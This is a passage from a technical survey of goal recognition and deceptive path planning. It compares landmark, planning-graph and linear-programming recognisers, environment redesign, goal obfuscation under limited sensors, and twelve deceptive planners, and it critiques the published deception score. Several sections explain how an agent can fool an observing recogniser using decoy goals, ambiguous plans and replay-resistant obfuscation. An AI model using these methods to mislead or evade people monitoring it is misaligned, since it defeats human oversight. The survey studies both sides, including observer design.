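Mirroring calls a planner less often, but each call can still be slow. *A Fast Goal Recognition Technique based on Interaction Estimates* (E-Martín, R-Moreno and Smith, 2015) kept the 2010 formula but replaced the planner with quick estimates of plan costs.

Their program builds a *planning graph*. The first layer contains the facts that are true now, the second contains the actions those facts allow, the third contains the facts those actions could produce, and so on. The program passes costs from each layer to the next. A fact costs as much as the cheapest way of producing it, and the cost of making an action possible depends on its preconditions.

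Adding up the costs of separate facts can be misleading, because one action may help to achieve two facts, or achieving one may get in the way of the other. The program therefore keeps a number for each pair of facts:

I(p, q) = cost(p and q) − cost(p) − cost(q)

This *interaction* is negative if achieving the two facts together has a lower total cost than achieving them separately, positive if they interfere with each other, and infinite if they cannot both be true. The estimated cost of a goal is the sum of the costs of its facts and the interactions between them.

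The program finds the facts and actions that are incompatible with the observations, deletes them from the graph and estimates the costs again. The increase in each goal's estimated cost serves as its cost difference in the 2010 formula. E-Martín and colleagues used the ordinary optimal cost instead of the cost of avoiding the observations, as Masters and Sardina did two years later.

They compared the method with the 2010 recogniser on six of Ramírez and Geffner's domains, with 15 problems in each. When the observer had seen half the actions, the new method took 0.2 seconds instead of 214 for network intrusion, and 1.3 seconds instead of 508 for spelling with blocks. The 2010 recogniser ranked the real goal first or joint first in all the problems in these two domains, while the new method did so in 93% of the intrusion problems and 40% of the block problems. For an agent collecting keys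 in a grid, the new method took 97 seconds and the 2010 recogniser took 80.

The estimated costs can also be impossible. In one of the paper's examples, a goal requires three actions that cost 2, 1 and 3. The program correctly estimates the total cost as 6, but lowers the estimate to 5 when the plan must include two of those actions. This is impossible because adding a requirement can never reduce the minimum cost. The error doesn't affect the result in that example, because the observations rule out the only other goal, but it could change the ranking of two close candidates.

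### Landmarks

A *landmark* for a goal is a fact that must become true, or an action that must occur, in every plan for that goal. If a parcel has to travel by air, "the parcel is in the plane" is a landmark. *Landmark-Based Plan Recognition* (Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2016) used landmarks to narrow down the candidate goals. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) used them to build complete recognisers that need no planner.

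Their program finds the landmarks for each goal by working backwards. If every action that produces a necessary fact requires some other fact, that other fact may be a landmark too. To check, the program removes all the actions that produce it and tests whether the goal becomes unreachable, using a simplified problem in which actions never delete anything. Finding all the landmarks is as hard as planning, so the program finds only some of them. It has to run this search only once for each goal.

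The program counts a landmark as achieved when it appears among the preconditions or effects of an observed action. It also counts any landmarks that must have come earlier, which helps to fill gaps in the record. The basic score is

score(G) = average over the facts in G of (landmarks achieved / landmarks found)

The recogniser returns the goal with the highest score, along with any others within a chosen margin. A second version gives less weight to landmarks that several goals share. For example, a landmark shared by three candidate goals counts a third as much as a landmark that belongs to only one.

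In Pereira and colleagues' example, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. At the start, E is on A, D is on B, and R and S are clear on the table. The observer sees the agent lift E off A and put it on D. The basic scores are 0.66 for RED, 0.54 for BED and 0.58 for SAD, so the recogniser correctly picks RED.

The landmark score gives the right answer for a poor reason, though. It puts RED ahead of BED only because R was already clear before the agent did anything, and it places SAD above BED. RED and BED each take six actions, and both plans must include the two observed moves. SAD takes eight actions, or ten if the agent puts E on D and has to take it off again. A recogniser based on costs would therefore rate RED and BED equal and put SAD last.

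In *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited*, Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues (2023) found that landmarks already true in the initial state brought no benefit and that recognition improved without them.

Pereira and colleagues tested their recognisers on thousands of problems from 15 domains and allowed each program 20 minutes per problem. The table shows results for six domains with half the actions observed. The percentages are the share of problems in which the real goal was among those returned, and the numbers in brackets are the average number of goals returned. The landmark results are for the basic score with no margin.

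| Domain | Candidates | Landmarks | Time | Planning graph | Time | 2010 method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student on a campus | 2 | 93% (1.0) | 0.06 s | 67% (1.3) | 0.7 s | 100% (1.0) | 1.3 s |
| Network intrusion | 15 | 99% (1.0) | 0.11 s | 94% (1.5) | 0.5 s | 100% (1.0) | 6.2 s |
| Cars on a ferry | 7.5 | 95% (1.1) | 0.09 s | 100% (7.6) | 8.3 s | 67% (1.2) | 663 s |
| Drivers and trucks | 10.5 | 73% (1.2) | 0.31 s | 80% (4.6) | 64 s | 49% (1.3) | 852 s |
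| Spelling with blocks | 20 | 65% (1.1) | 0.18 s | 81% (10.7) | 34 s | 84% (7.2) | 1,284 s |
| Robots in a dockyard | 7.25 | 67% (1.0) | 0.56 s | 99% (6.3) | 56 s | 33% (2.0) | 1,502 s |

With a margin of 20 percentage points, the landmark recogniser included the real goal in at least 96% of the problems in every row. In the block domain, it did this by returning about six of the 20 candidate goals.

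The speed advantage is clear, but the accuracy figures need careful interpretation. The planning-graph recogniser's perfect score in the ferry domain means little because it returned almost every candidate goal. Pereira and colleagues report that the program they obtained behaved unexpectedly in some domains and gave every goal the same score.

The 2010 method's low accuracy probably reflects the 20-minute time limit more than its formula. In the ferry domain, its accuracy fell from 89% with a tenth of the actions observed to 50% with all of them observed, while its average running time rose from 252 to 1,015 seconds. More evidence should not make a recogniser less accurate, but it does make the planning problems harder to finish in time. With half the actions observed, using landmarks to discard unlikely goals beforehand cut the running time from 663 to 54 seconds and raised accuracy from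 67% to 99%. Landmarks therefore gave better answers within the time limit, but these tests do not show whether they would beat a cost-based recogniser with unlimited time.

*Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space* (2023) later compared the landmark method with mirroring, with mixed results. On four of these domains, mirroring took 27 to 117 seconds per problem, while the landmark method took 0.15 to 1.5 seconds. In the block domain, 40% of the goals the landmark method returned were correct, compared with 19% for mirroring. In the other three domains, mirroring was more precise by one to six percentage points.

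Landmarks work worst when there are many ways to reach a goal or few observations. On the running grid, an agent can avoid any cell except its start and its goal, so each goal has only those two landmarks. Both goals therefore score 0.5 until the agent reaches one of them.

The score also never falls, so it cannot show that an agent has abandoned a goal. On path C, the decoy goal's score rises to 1 when the agent passes through it and stays there. The real goal also scores 1 when the agent reaches it, so the two goals tie. Pereira and colleagues proved that the correct goal always ranks first, possibly tied, once the recogniser has seen a complete plan, provided no candidate goal is part of another. The proof covers this case, but a tie at the end does not help an observer who had to act earlier. Later planners for deceptive agents deliberately use landmarks of decoy goals.

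### Counting actions with linear programming

Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming*, combined landmarks with cost estimates. Their program gives each action a variable Y, the number of times the action occurs in a plan, and solves

minimise Σ cost(o) · Y(o), subject to conditions that every plan for the goal must meet

A landmark supplies one such condition. If every plan must include at least one of three actions, their counts must add up to at least 1. The program usually allows fractional counts, which makes it a *linear program* and much easier to solve. It also ignores the order of the actions, so the solution may not match any plan the agent could carry out. The result is a lower bound on the cost of reaching the goal, and adding conditions can raise this bound but never lower it.

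The observations also become conditions. On the running grid, suppose the observer has seen the agent move left four times. To reach the real goal, the agent must then move right eight times and up six times, for a total of at least 18 moves, compared with 10 before. The bound for the decoy goal remains 10. In this case, the bounds equal the exact minimum number of moves for each goal, and the observer can calculate them without finding a path.

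The method can also allow for false observations if the observer specifies how many there may be. Earlier recognisers mostly allowed for missing observations but not false ones, although the landmark method tolerates some.

Meneguzzi and colleagues also changed how to judge a recogniser's answer. The usual tests count only the agent's own goal as correct, even if the observations fit another goal just as well. Their *reference solution set* contains every goal whose cheapest plan consistent with the observations, divided by that goal's optimal cost, gives a ratio no higher than that of the agent's actual plan. In one example, two goals each have an optimal cost of 3. The agent takes 7 actions to reach its goal, and the cheapest plan for the other goal that fits the observations takes 9. Since 9/3 is more than 7/3, only the agent's goal is in the set. If the other plan had also taken 7 actions,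 a recogniser would have been right to name both goals.

By this standard, the extra conditions helped mainly by ruling out incorrect goals. They raised the estimated costs of goals outside the reference set more than those of goals inside it.

### Incomplete models and learned recognisers

All these methods require a model of what the agent can do. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) relaxes this requirement by allowing some of the model's preconditions and effects to be uncertain. It adapts landmark recognition to incomplete models of 15 domains and reports fast and accurate results at every level of incompleteness it tested. It also adapts mirroring to continuous domains where the observer has only an approximate model of how things move.

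A learned recogniser can do without a hand-written model, but it needs examples. The neural network that Cao and colleagues use as their observer trains on past journeys whose destinations are known. It takes a partial path as its input and gives a probability for each goal, and training adjusts it to reduce

loss = −log P(real goal | path)

The loss is large if the network gave the real goal a low probability. After training, the network can respond to a new path without solving any planning problems. According to Cao and colleagues, neural recognisers and hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods can handle noise and missing observations, and answer quickly even when there are many candidate goals.

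Inefficient behaviour should also be less of a problem for a trained network if it is regular. If drivers bound for the harbour habitually take the longer coast road, a cost-based recogniser counts the extra distance against the harbour every time, whereas a trained network can learn that the coast road suggests the harbour. But the network has less relevant training data if the city opens a second harbour or closes the coast road, while the cost-based recogniser only needs an updated map.

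An observer that learns only from honest journeys can still be deceived. Cao and colleagues first train their network on non-deceptive paths, so it starts out as naive as Masters and Sardina's observer, but they then retrain it on the deceiver's own journeys.

### Goal recognition design

The alternative is to change the environment. In 2014, Sarah Keren, Avigdor Gal and Erez Karpas introduced *goal recognition design*, in which a designer alters what agents can do so that their goals become apparent sooner. For example, an airport designer might move a barrier so that passengers for two gates separate near the entrance, and can do this without knowing any particular passenger's destination.

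*Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) defines the *worst-case distinctiveness* of a pair of goals as the length of the longest sequence of actions that can begin a plan for either goal. The environment's value is the highest for any pair, so a lower value is better for the observer. In the simplest version, agents are efficient and only optimal plans count.

On a map, a designer can calculate this without listing every plan. A node n is on an optimal path from the start s to a goal g if

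optc(s, n) + optc(n, g) = optc(s, g)

An efficient agent can reach any node that passes this test for two goals without revealing which of them it is pursuing. If every move has length 1, the worst-case distinctiveness is the distance from the start to the furthest such node.

On the running grid, shortest paths to the real goal only go right and up, and those to the decoy only go left and up. Both can include the moves up column 4, so the furthest shared node is (4,6) and the worst-case distinctiveness is 6.

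The designer can reduce it to zero by closing one connection, between (4,0) and (4,1). An efficient agent must then start by moving right for the real goal or left for the decoy, so its first move reveals its goal. Both goals are still 10 moves from the start, so honest agents travel no farther, though they have fewer routes to choose from.

Finding the best closures is harder on larger maps because testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Even this grid has 110 connections between neighbouring cells, so there are 5,995 ways to close two of them and 215,820 ways to close three.

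### Agents with moves to spare

The result of zero depends on the agent being efficient. In 2015, Keren, Gal and Karpas extended goal recognition design to agents that waste up to a fixed number of moves, k. The designer then looks for the longest sequence of moves that can begin a path to either goal, where each path may be up to k moves longer than the shortest path to that goal.

The table compares the original grid with two altered ones. The first has the closure between (4,0) and (4,1). The second instead has a wall between columns 4 and 5, open only in the bottom row.

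| Budget above the optimal cost | Original grid | One connection closed | Wall with a gap at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 moves | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 moves | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 8 moves | 14 | 14 | 8 |

With two moves to spare, the agent can go left one, up six and right one. It is then at (4,6) after eight moves and can still reach either goal in 12. The single closure therefore doesn't change the worst case once the agent is allowed a small detour.

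A short calculation shows why the wall works better. As before, let *a* and *b* be the distances from the start to the two goals and *c* the distance between the goals. Suppose the agent has made L moves, is now at node n, and can still reach either goal within its budget. Then L plus the distance from n to the first goal is at most a + k, and L plus the distance from n to the second is at most b + k. If distances are the same in both directions, the distances from n to the two goals add up to at least c. Adding the two conditions therefore gives

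L ≤ (a + b − c) / 2 + k

The single closure changes none of these distances, so the limit remains 6 + k. The wall increases the distance between the goals from 8 to 20 without changing a or b, which reduces the limit to k. A designer who expects wasteful agents should therefore lengthen the route from one goal to the other as well as separate the shortest paths.

### Distinctiveness and deception

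The expression (a + b − c)/2 also equals a − r, where r is the radius of maximum probability. On a map where every move costs 1, it is therefore the greatest extent a deceptive path can have under Masters and Sardina's formula. An efficient agent's worst-case distinctiveness can never exceed this value. On the original grid, the greatest extent and the worst-case distinctiveness are both 6, and path B achieves both.

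Worst-case distinctiveness describes an environment and covers every path the designer allows, while the last deceptive point describes one path and depends on how a particular observer ranks the goals. A guard deciding where to put barriers therefore needs the first measure, and an agent choosing a route needs the second.

Worst-case distinctiveness measures how long an agent's actions can remain compatible with two goals, so it captures ambiguity but not false beliefs. If only optimal paths count, a step that is optimal only for the decoy goal is treated as proof that the agent wants the decoy. That conclusion is correct for an honest agent, but a deceptive agent takes the same step to make the observer believe it.

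Redesign can therefore make simulation easier. On the grid with one connection closed, the agent can reach the real goal in 12 moves by going left one, up six and right five. Masters and Sardina's observer ranks the decoy first from the first move until the agent gets back to column 4, in the top row. The last deceptive point is still (4,6), as on path B.

The agent could have taken the same path before the closure, but the observer's situation has changed. On the original grid, many honest agents would start by moving up, and she would have to wait before deciding where to send the assassin. Now every efficient agent turns left or right at once, which gives her a reason to act on the first move. The agent can no longer keep her unsure without making extra moves, but with two extra moves it can give her a false belief that she has more reason to trust.

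The wall gives better protection because it makes the radius for the real goal 10, the whole distance from the start, so no path can have an extent above zero. The agent can still mislead the observer for a while by setting off to the left, but it has to return to the start and make the entire journey with its real goal exposed. A trip via the decoy goal would take 30 moves.

Designers can have aims besides early recognition of the goal. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* also describes *worst-case plan distinctiveness*, the longest initial sequence of actions that two different plans can share. This measure matters if the observer needs to know the agent's route as well as its destination. On the original grid, two shortest paths to the real goal can be identical for eight moves and differ only in the order of the last two, so an observer may know the goal for most of the journey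 without knowing which way the agent will enter the final cell.

The same work also covers the opposite aim, *goal privacy*, in which the designer makes goals harder to tell apart. The designer compares the sets of all possible plan beginnings for two goals and tries to make them the same. On the grid, the sets differ from the first move, because going right is efficient only for an agent headed to the real goal. If every agent had to leave the start through a long corridor, the first moves would be the same for both goals, and an agent could keep its goal private there without planning deception.

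## Hiding goals in general planning problems, 2016–2023

In the work described so far, the observer sees all of the agent's actions or misses some of them. Real sensors can also give the same reading for different actions. A phone with its GPS switched off reports only which mast it is near, and a gate sensor may register a truck without showing what is inside. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2016), in *Privacy Preserving Plans in Partially Observable Environments*, studied how an agent can use these limits to keep its goal private. Their method applies to any classical planning problem, with or without a map.

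### What the sensor shows

The observer in this work receives *observation tokens* instead of seeing actions. A sensor model lists the tokens that each action may produce. Two actions can share a token, one action can produce different tokens, and an empty token means the observer notices nothing. A path is *non-distinctive* if it can produce a sequence of tokens that also fits a path to another goal. Worst-case distinctiveness is the length of the longest non-distinctive path.

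In the running grid example, this value was 6 when the observer saw everything. Suppose instead that her sensor distinguishes sideways moves from upward ones but not left from right. Path A then produces four "sideways" tokens followed by six "up" tokens, and so does its mirror image, which ends at the decoy goal. The value rises to 10, the length of the whole path, and the observer still doesn't know the agent's goal after it arrives. Masters and Sardina's observer always knew the goal by then.

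To find the value for other problems, Keren and colleagues compile the question into a planning problem with two imaginary agents that start in the same state but have different goals. After each action, an agent has to declare its token. The agents can declare together as long as their tokens match, but once they declare separately, they can never declare together again. Joint declarations have a slightly lower cost, so the lowest-cost solution delays the first separate declaration for as long as possible. The difference is too small to justify a detour, so both agents still follow optimal plans. The number of actions the first agent takes before the split is the most it can take while hiding its goal behind the other agent's. The program repeats this for every ordered pair of goals and takes the highest result.

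Keren and colleagues compared sensors on 20 package-delivery problems, 12 block problems and 34 grids of 25 by 25 cells. All the sensors except the first also miss certain actions completely.

| What the observer's sensor shows | Packages | Blocks | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 1 | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| All but certain actions | 1.2 | 6.1 | 3.02 |
| The object moved, but not the type of action | 1.2 | 6.1 | – |
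| The type of action, but not the object | 13 | 8.5 | – |
| Groups of four cells as one | – | – | 3.09 |
| A token that varies from one occasion to the next | 13 | 8.5 | 3.18 |

The average jumps to 13 for packages because every delivery involves loading, driving and flying, and an observer who learns only the type of action can hardly tell one delivery from another. If she learns which package or truck is involved, the agent can hide its goal for barely more than one action. The averages cover only the problems that the planner solved within 30 minutes, a share that ranged from 70% to 100%.

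Keren and colleagues also proved that a more refined sensor can never increase worst-case distinctiveness. One sensor is more refined than another if it never hides an action that the other always shows and never confuses actions that the other tells apart. Switching off a phone's GPS therefore never reduces its owner's privacy by this measure.

With a noisy sensor, the measure counts every possible token, however unlikely, so one lucky sequence of misreadings can give a path a high value. The value is an upper limit on how long the agent's goal can stay private, and the sensor may well reveal the goal earlier.

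### Plans that fit several goals

Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, wanted a guarantee instead of an upper limit. In their model, each pair of an action and its resulting state produces one fixed observation, but several pairs can produce the same one. The observer receives all the observations after the agent has finished.

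Their example is a port that has to ship a sensitive crate. The observer knows what is in the port at the start, and her informants report when the port loads or receives something, but not what it was. Suppose the port starts with only the sensitive crate. If it loads that crate and then receives new cargo, the observer can work out what is on the ship. If it receives the new cargo first, the ship could be carrying any of the crates. The two plans contain the same actions at the same cost, as paths A and B do on the grid.

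The observer keeps track of a *belief state*, the set of all states consistent with what she has observed. When a new observation o arrives, she updates the set b:

new b = all states that some action can reach from a state in b while producing o

On the grid with the sensor that confuses left and right, she begins with the set {(4,0)}. After one sideways move the set becomes {(3,0), (5,0)}, and after two it becomes {(2,0), (4,0), (6,0)}. At the end of path A, the set contains the top-row cells in columns 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, which include both candidate goals.

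A plan is *k-ambiguous* if it reaches the real goal and at least k candidate goals are possible in the final belief state. Path A is 2-ambiguous with this sensor. No path on the grid is 2-ambiguous if the observer sees everything, because the observer then knows which cell the agent ends in.

This observer doesn't assume the agent is efficient. Her belief state includes (4,6), which the agent could reach only by wasting four sideways moves. She is therefore harder to surprise than Masters and Sardina's naive observer. But she ignores useful evidence, because she gives a goal that fits only an absurd plan as much weight as one that fits a sensible plan.

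Finding such a plan requires searching over belief states, which are sets of states. Each added fluent doubles the number of states and squares the number of possible belief states. With twenty fluents, there are about a million states, and the number of possible belief states has more than 315,000 digits. Kulkarni and colleagues proved that deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory required grows exponentially with problem size.

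Their program avoids most of this work by carrying the full belief state along each path but comparing paths by only part of it. In the first pass, it treats two paths as duplicates if they bring the agent to the same actual state, and explores only one of them. This can discard a path that would have left the observer with a more useful belief. If the first pass fails, the program compares paths by the actual state plus one other state from the belief, then plus two, and so on. To guide the search, it estimates the cost of reaching the target goal from the agent's actual state and the cost of reaching each of the other k − 1 goals from the belief state, then adds the first estimate to the highest of the others. The first pass solved most of the test problems.

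The same search can also find plans that make goals clear. A *j-legible* plan leaves at most j goals possible. To find one, the program changes the final test and steers away from the unwanted goals instead of towards them. Kulkarni and colleagues generated 50 problems in each of three domains, with five candidate goals. They required an ambiguous plan to leave at least three goals possible and a legible plan to leave at most two. The observer saw only the type of each action.

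| Domain | Optimal plan: actions | Time | Ambiguous plan: actions | Time | Legible plan: actions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 9.6 | 1 s | 12.3 | 197 s | 12.4 | 214 s |
| Package delivery | 23.7 | 8 s | 28.6 | 206 s | 27.3 | 248 s |
| Drivers and trucks | 11.2 | 2 s | 14.3 | 145 s | 13.5 | 186 s |

Hiding the goal made plans 21% to 28% longer, and revealing it made them 15% to 29% longer, so with a poor sensor, revealing a goal takes about as much effort as hiding it. These averages exclude 25 of the 150 problems, which the program failed to solve within 20 minutes.

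Kulkarni and colleagues also considered an observer who already knows the goal, such as where the port is sending the crate, but not the steps. The program then searches for a record that fits several very different plans, or several similar ones if the agent wants to be understood. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019) combined the two aims in one plan that hides the goal from an adversary while making it clear to an ally with a different sensor.

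### An observer who runs the planner

A k-ambiguous plan may still reveal the goal if the observer has a copy of the planner. In a *replay attack*, she runs the planner once for each candidate goal and checks which run reproduces the observations she recorded.

Path C shows the danger if the planner always sends the agent via the decoy. An observer who runs the planner for both goals finds that an agent bound for the top-right corner first moves left, and one bound for the top-left corner first moves right. The first move therefore reveals the goal, although it would have made a naive observer think the decoy was the goal. Path B resists this attack if the planner also produces its mirror image for the other goal, because both runs then begin with the same six moves up.

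An obfuscating planner is *secure* if its output doesn't depend on which of the protected goals is real, at least until the last possible moment. According to Price and colleagues, a 2018 planner by Kulkarni, Klenk, Rane and Soroush generates the same plan for every goal and deviates only at the end. The survey *Explicability?* (2018) notes that, unlike a secure planner, an earlier planner that preserves privacy in Keren and colleagues' sense, or deceives in Masters and Sardina's, may switch to another plan when rerun for another goal.

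The 2019 program uses random choices to hide the real goal. It picks k candidate goals at random, always including the real one, and then picks one of the k at random as the search's target. Once it has a sequence of observations that fits all k, it discards the plan and searches for another that produces the same observations but reaches the real goal. The sequence therefore gives no information about which of the k goals is real. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that even an observer with unlimited computing power has at most a 1/k chance of identifying it. Producing the final plan this way took 28% to 60% longer than producing the ambiguous sequence alone.

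The figure of 1/k depends on the goals being equally likely beforehand. If the observer already thinks one of three goals is ten times as likely as either of the others, a record that fits all three leaves her as confident in that goal as before.

This protection also covers only one journey. Suppose there are five candidate goals, k is 3, and the agent pursues the same goal five times, drawing two new decoys at random each time. Each wrong goal has an even chance of being drawn each time, so it has a 1 in 32 chance of being drawn all five times. If each record fits only the real goal and that journey's decoys, an observer who knows the goal hasn't changed can compare the five records and identify it at least 87% of the time. An agent that returns to the same place would do better to keep the same decoys.

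### Obfuscation as an optimisation problem

Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco (2020), in *An Optimization Approach to Robust Goal Obfuscation*, did keep the same decoys. Their agent chooses a *strategy*, a fixed set of paths with at least one to every destination. They assume the observer knows the whole set. She sees exactly where the agent is at some locations and nothing elsewhere.

For each path, they find the first point at which all the paths in the set that match the agent's movements lead to the same destination. The cost of the rest of the journey is the path's *disclosing distance*. For a set of paths P, λ(P) is the largest disclosing distance of any path, and C(P) is the largest ratio of a path's cost to the optimal cost for its destination. This gives two optimisation problems:

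minimise C(P), subject to λ(P) ≤ λ
minimise λ(P), subject to C(P) ≤ C

The first is for an agent that needs a certain level of secrecy, and the second is for one with a limited budget. Both require planning all the journeys together, because a path to one destination hides the goal only if a path to another shares its beginning.

On the running grid, the set containing path B and its mirror image solves both problems. The two paths separate after (4,6), so the observer learns the destination at the next cell, three moves from the end. No other set has a λ(P) below 3. Adding path A would raise λ(P) to 9, because it would be the only path in the set that starts by going right, and an agent's first move along it would reveal the destination.

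An agent can hide which of two destinations it is heading for if some point lies close to both. It takes the same route to that point in either case and branches off there. This does not work for an isolated destination, such as a remote village far from two neighbouring towns. If only convoys for the village ever take the village road, an observer can tell where any convoy on it is going. To prevent this, some convoys for the towns have to make a long detour, driving almost to the village before turning back to a point between the towns, where their routes split.

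Bernardini and colleagues proved that any strategy that achieves a given λ can be replaced by one made only of these pairs and triples of paths, at the same cost or less. If no two destinations are close enough to share a branching point, no strategy can achieve the required λ, whatever the budget. The program can therefore find an exact optimum by calculating shortest paths between possible branching points, and the number of these calculations grows at most with the cube of the number of destinations.

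With 12 destinations, this took less than four minutes on average on a 200-by-200 grid, and about six minutes on a map of Denver. In tests on other maps, the cost of a strategy fell sharply when λ passed certain thresholds, where a lower-cost branching point became available.

An example on a 10-by-10 grid, with two destinations close together and two isolated, shows the benefit of planning the paths together. If the agent uses Keren and colleagues' method, which picks the most ambiguous path for each destination separately, an observer who learns these paths can recognise journeys to one of the isolated destinations from the first move. A joint strategy of the same cost hides that destination for four moves, however much the observer learns.

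The guarantee is only that at least two destinations remain possible, and one may still be more likely than the others. The agent picks at random among its paths to the chosen destination. In the 10-by-10 example, the construction gives one path to each isolated destination and three to each of the other two. If these paths separate near the start, an agent heading for one isolated destination always takes the route that passes close to it, while agents heading for the two neighbouring destinations take that route a third of the time. With equal priors, an observer who sees the agent on that route can give the isolated destination a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3 + 1/3), or 0.6.

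When the observer can see only some locations, Bernardini and colleagues replace the map with a smaller one that contains only those locations, joined by the shortest hidden routes between them. The smaller map preserves the order of sightings but not their timing. An observer with a clock could learn more, for example by noticing that a convoy has not reached a camera on time.

### Twelve planners without a map

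These methods are all designed to keep the agent's goal ambiguous. Price and colleagues instead wanted plans that mislead observers in any classical planning domain, and they tested twelve ways to produce them. In each, the agent reaches an intermediate state or makes a set of facts true before it completes its real goal.

Four methods use landmarks. In the first, the agent completes the decoy goal that shares the most landmarks with the real one. In the second, it starts by achieving only the shared landmarks. In the third, it achieves the shared landmarks, then those that only the decoy needs, then those that only the real goal needs. In the fourth, it orders the real goal's landmarks by how many candidate goals need them.

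The other eight methods use a central or remote state. A *centroid* is a state with the lowest average cost to the candidate goals, and a *minimum covering state* is one with the lowest maximum cost to them. Price and colleagues used four versions of each. One considers all the candidates, one leaves out the real goal, one considers only the real goal and the candidate nearest the start, and one looks for a state far from the goals. On the running grid, the minimum covering state for both goals is (4,6), which is four moves from each and lies on path B.

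To score a plan, Price and colleagues call an action truthful if it begins an optimal plan from the current state to the real goal, and deceptive otherwise. They then define

deceptive quantity = deceptive actions / all actions
deception cost = (cost of the plan − optimal cost) / cost of the plan
deception score = deceptive quantity / deception cost

with a score of 0 for any plan of optimal cost.

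In one example, an agent moves through a grid where it has to collect coloured keys to open padlocks. The real goal requires four keys, and a decoy goal requires three of the same ones. The optimal plan takes 24 actions. If the agent collects the three shared keys first, starting with the nearest, the plan takes 30 actions, of which four are deceptive. The deceptive quantity is 0.13 (4/30), the deception cost is 0.2 (6/30), and the score is 0.67. If the agent completes the decoy goal and then returns for the fourth key, the plan takes 48 actions, of which 14 are deceptive, and the score is 0.58.

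### Results in three domains

Price and colleagues made ten problems in each of three domains, with three candidate goals per problem. They ran two recognisers on the plans, mirroring alone and mirroring combined with landmarks. In the table, "wrong" is the share of the plan during which the recogniser did not rank the real goal first. The figure for mirroring alone comes first, followed by the figure for the combination. Simulation, their baseline, goes to the nearest other goal before the real one.

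| Method | Keys in a grid: cost | Wrong | Blocks: cost | Wrong | Packages: cost | Wrong | Time for packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal plan | 6.8 | 72%, 31% | 8.0 | 54%, 33% | 13.7 | 44%, 40% | 0.6 s |
| Simulation | 14.0 | 92%, 83% | 17.7 | 87%, 79% | 21.3 | 90%, 91% | 2.6 s |
| Decoy with most similar landmarks | 15.6 | 88%, 85% | 21.9 | 89%, 79% | 22.3 | 90%, 91% | 1.4 s |
| Shared landmarks first | 6.8 | 72%, 31% | 13.0 | 61%, 40% | 17.5 | 64%, 40% | 0.6 s |
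| Centroid of all goals | 10.8 | 79%, 69% | 10.8 | 60%, 42% | 16.7 | 48%, 41% | 124 s |
| Centroid without the real goal | 11.6 | 85%, 73% | 12.6 | 60%, 57% | 22.9 | 83%, 78% | 151 s |
| Covering state, nearest and real goals | 8.2 | 85%, 75% | 12.0 | 65%, 41% | 16.0 | 69%, 54% | 66 s |

Simulation and the similar-landmarks method misled the recognisers most in nearly every test, but they made plans 55% to 174% longer than the optimum. Completing a decoy goal is still the most reliable way to fool a naive recogniser, as it was on maps, but it still makes plans much longer. Sharing landmarks gained nothing on the grids, where the plans were as long as ordinary optimal ones and no more deceptive. The methods that use central states were slow in the package domain because the program had to estimate the distance to every goal from a large number of states.

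### What the deception score measures

The deception score often didn't match how well plans misled the recognisers. In the package domain, the method using the centroid of all goals scored 0.81, among the highest, but its plans misled the recognisers hardly more than optimal plans did. Simulation scored 0.72 and misled both recognisers about 90% of the time. Price and colleagues conclude that the centroid and covering-state methods performed best in this domain, but this is true only when performance is measured by the deception score.

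The reason becomes clear when every action costs 1. A plan with n actions, d of them deceptive, and an optimal cost of n\* has a deceptive quantity of d/n and a deception cost of (n − n\*)/n. Dividing one by the other leaves

deception score = d / (n − n\*)

This score is the number of deceptive actions per extra action. Plan length cancels out, and the score doesn't measure how long or how strongly the observer believes in the wrong goal.

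On a four-connected grid, even this ratio cannot vary. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, each move takes the agent to a cell of the other colour, so its distance to the real goal switches between odd and even. One move can't change that distance by more than 1, so a truthful move reduces it by exactly 1 and a deceptive move increases it by exactly 1. A plan with k deceptive moves therefore needs k additional truthful moves to compensate, making it exactly 2k moves longer than the optimum. Its score is k/2k, or 0.5. This also holds on grids with walls, because walls don't change the colours of the other cells.

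Every path on such a grid thus scores either 0 or 0.5. The table adds path E, which takes one step right, steps back and then follows path A. The last column gives the extent by Masters and Sardina's measure.

| Path | Cost | Deceptive moves | Deceptive quantity | Deception cost | Score | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 18 | 4 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 6 |
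| D | 12 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 6 |
| E | 12 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0 |

Path C makes a naive observer favour the decoy for most of the journey, but it has the same score as path E, which makes her hesitate for a moment at the start. Path B keeps her unsure until four moves from the end and scores the same as path A.

The published results have the same pattern. All the average scores for the grid domain are multiples of 0.05, which is what ten problems scoring either 0 or 0.5 would produce. In that case, the column only counts the problems in which the agent wasted a move. One of the paper's illustrations shows a grid path of eight moves, one of them deceptive, where the optimal cost is six. The printed score is 0.8, but the definitions give 0.5.

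In other domains the score can vary, though not always sensibly. A truck that drives the wrong way has to drive back, so one deceptive action adds two actions to the plan. A truck that picks up an irrelevant parcel and can leave it on board adds only one. That plan scores 1, the highest possible with unit costs, even if the parcel doesn't matter to any observer.

The deceptive quantity is more informative. It is 0.22 for path C and 0.08 for path E, and it doesn't favor efficient paths. But it is also zero for path B, by the definition of a truthful action.

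### Whether ambiguity is deception

Price and colleagues defend the score of zero by arguing that an observer left with several possible goals, including the real one, believes nothing false. *Explicability?* draws a similar distinction, using "obfuscation" for hiding a goal, which need not mislead anyone, and treating deception as a special case of it. It also swaps the usual labels, using "simulation" for hiding the truth and "dissimulation" for showing the false. A practical argument for the strict view is that honest agents are often ambiguous too, so a measure that counts every ambiguous step as deceptive would often misclassify honest behavior.

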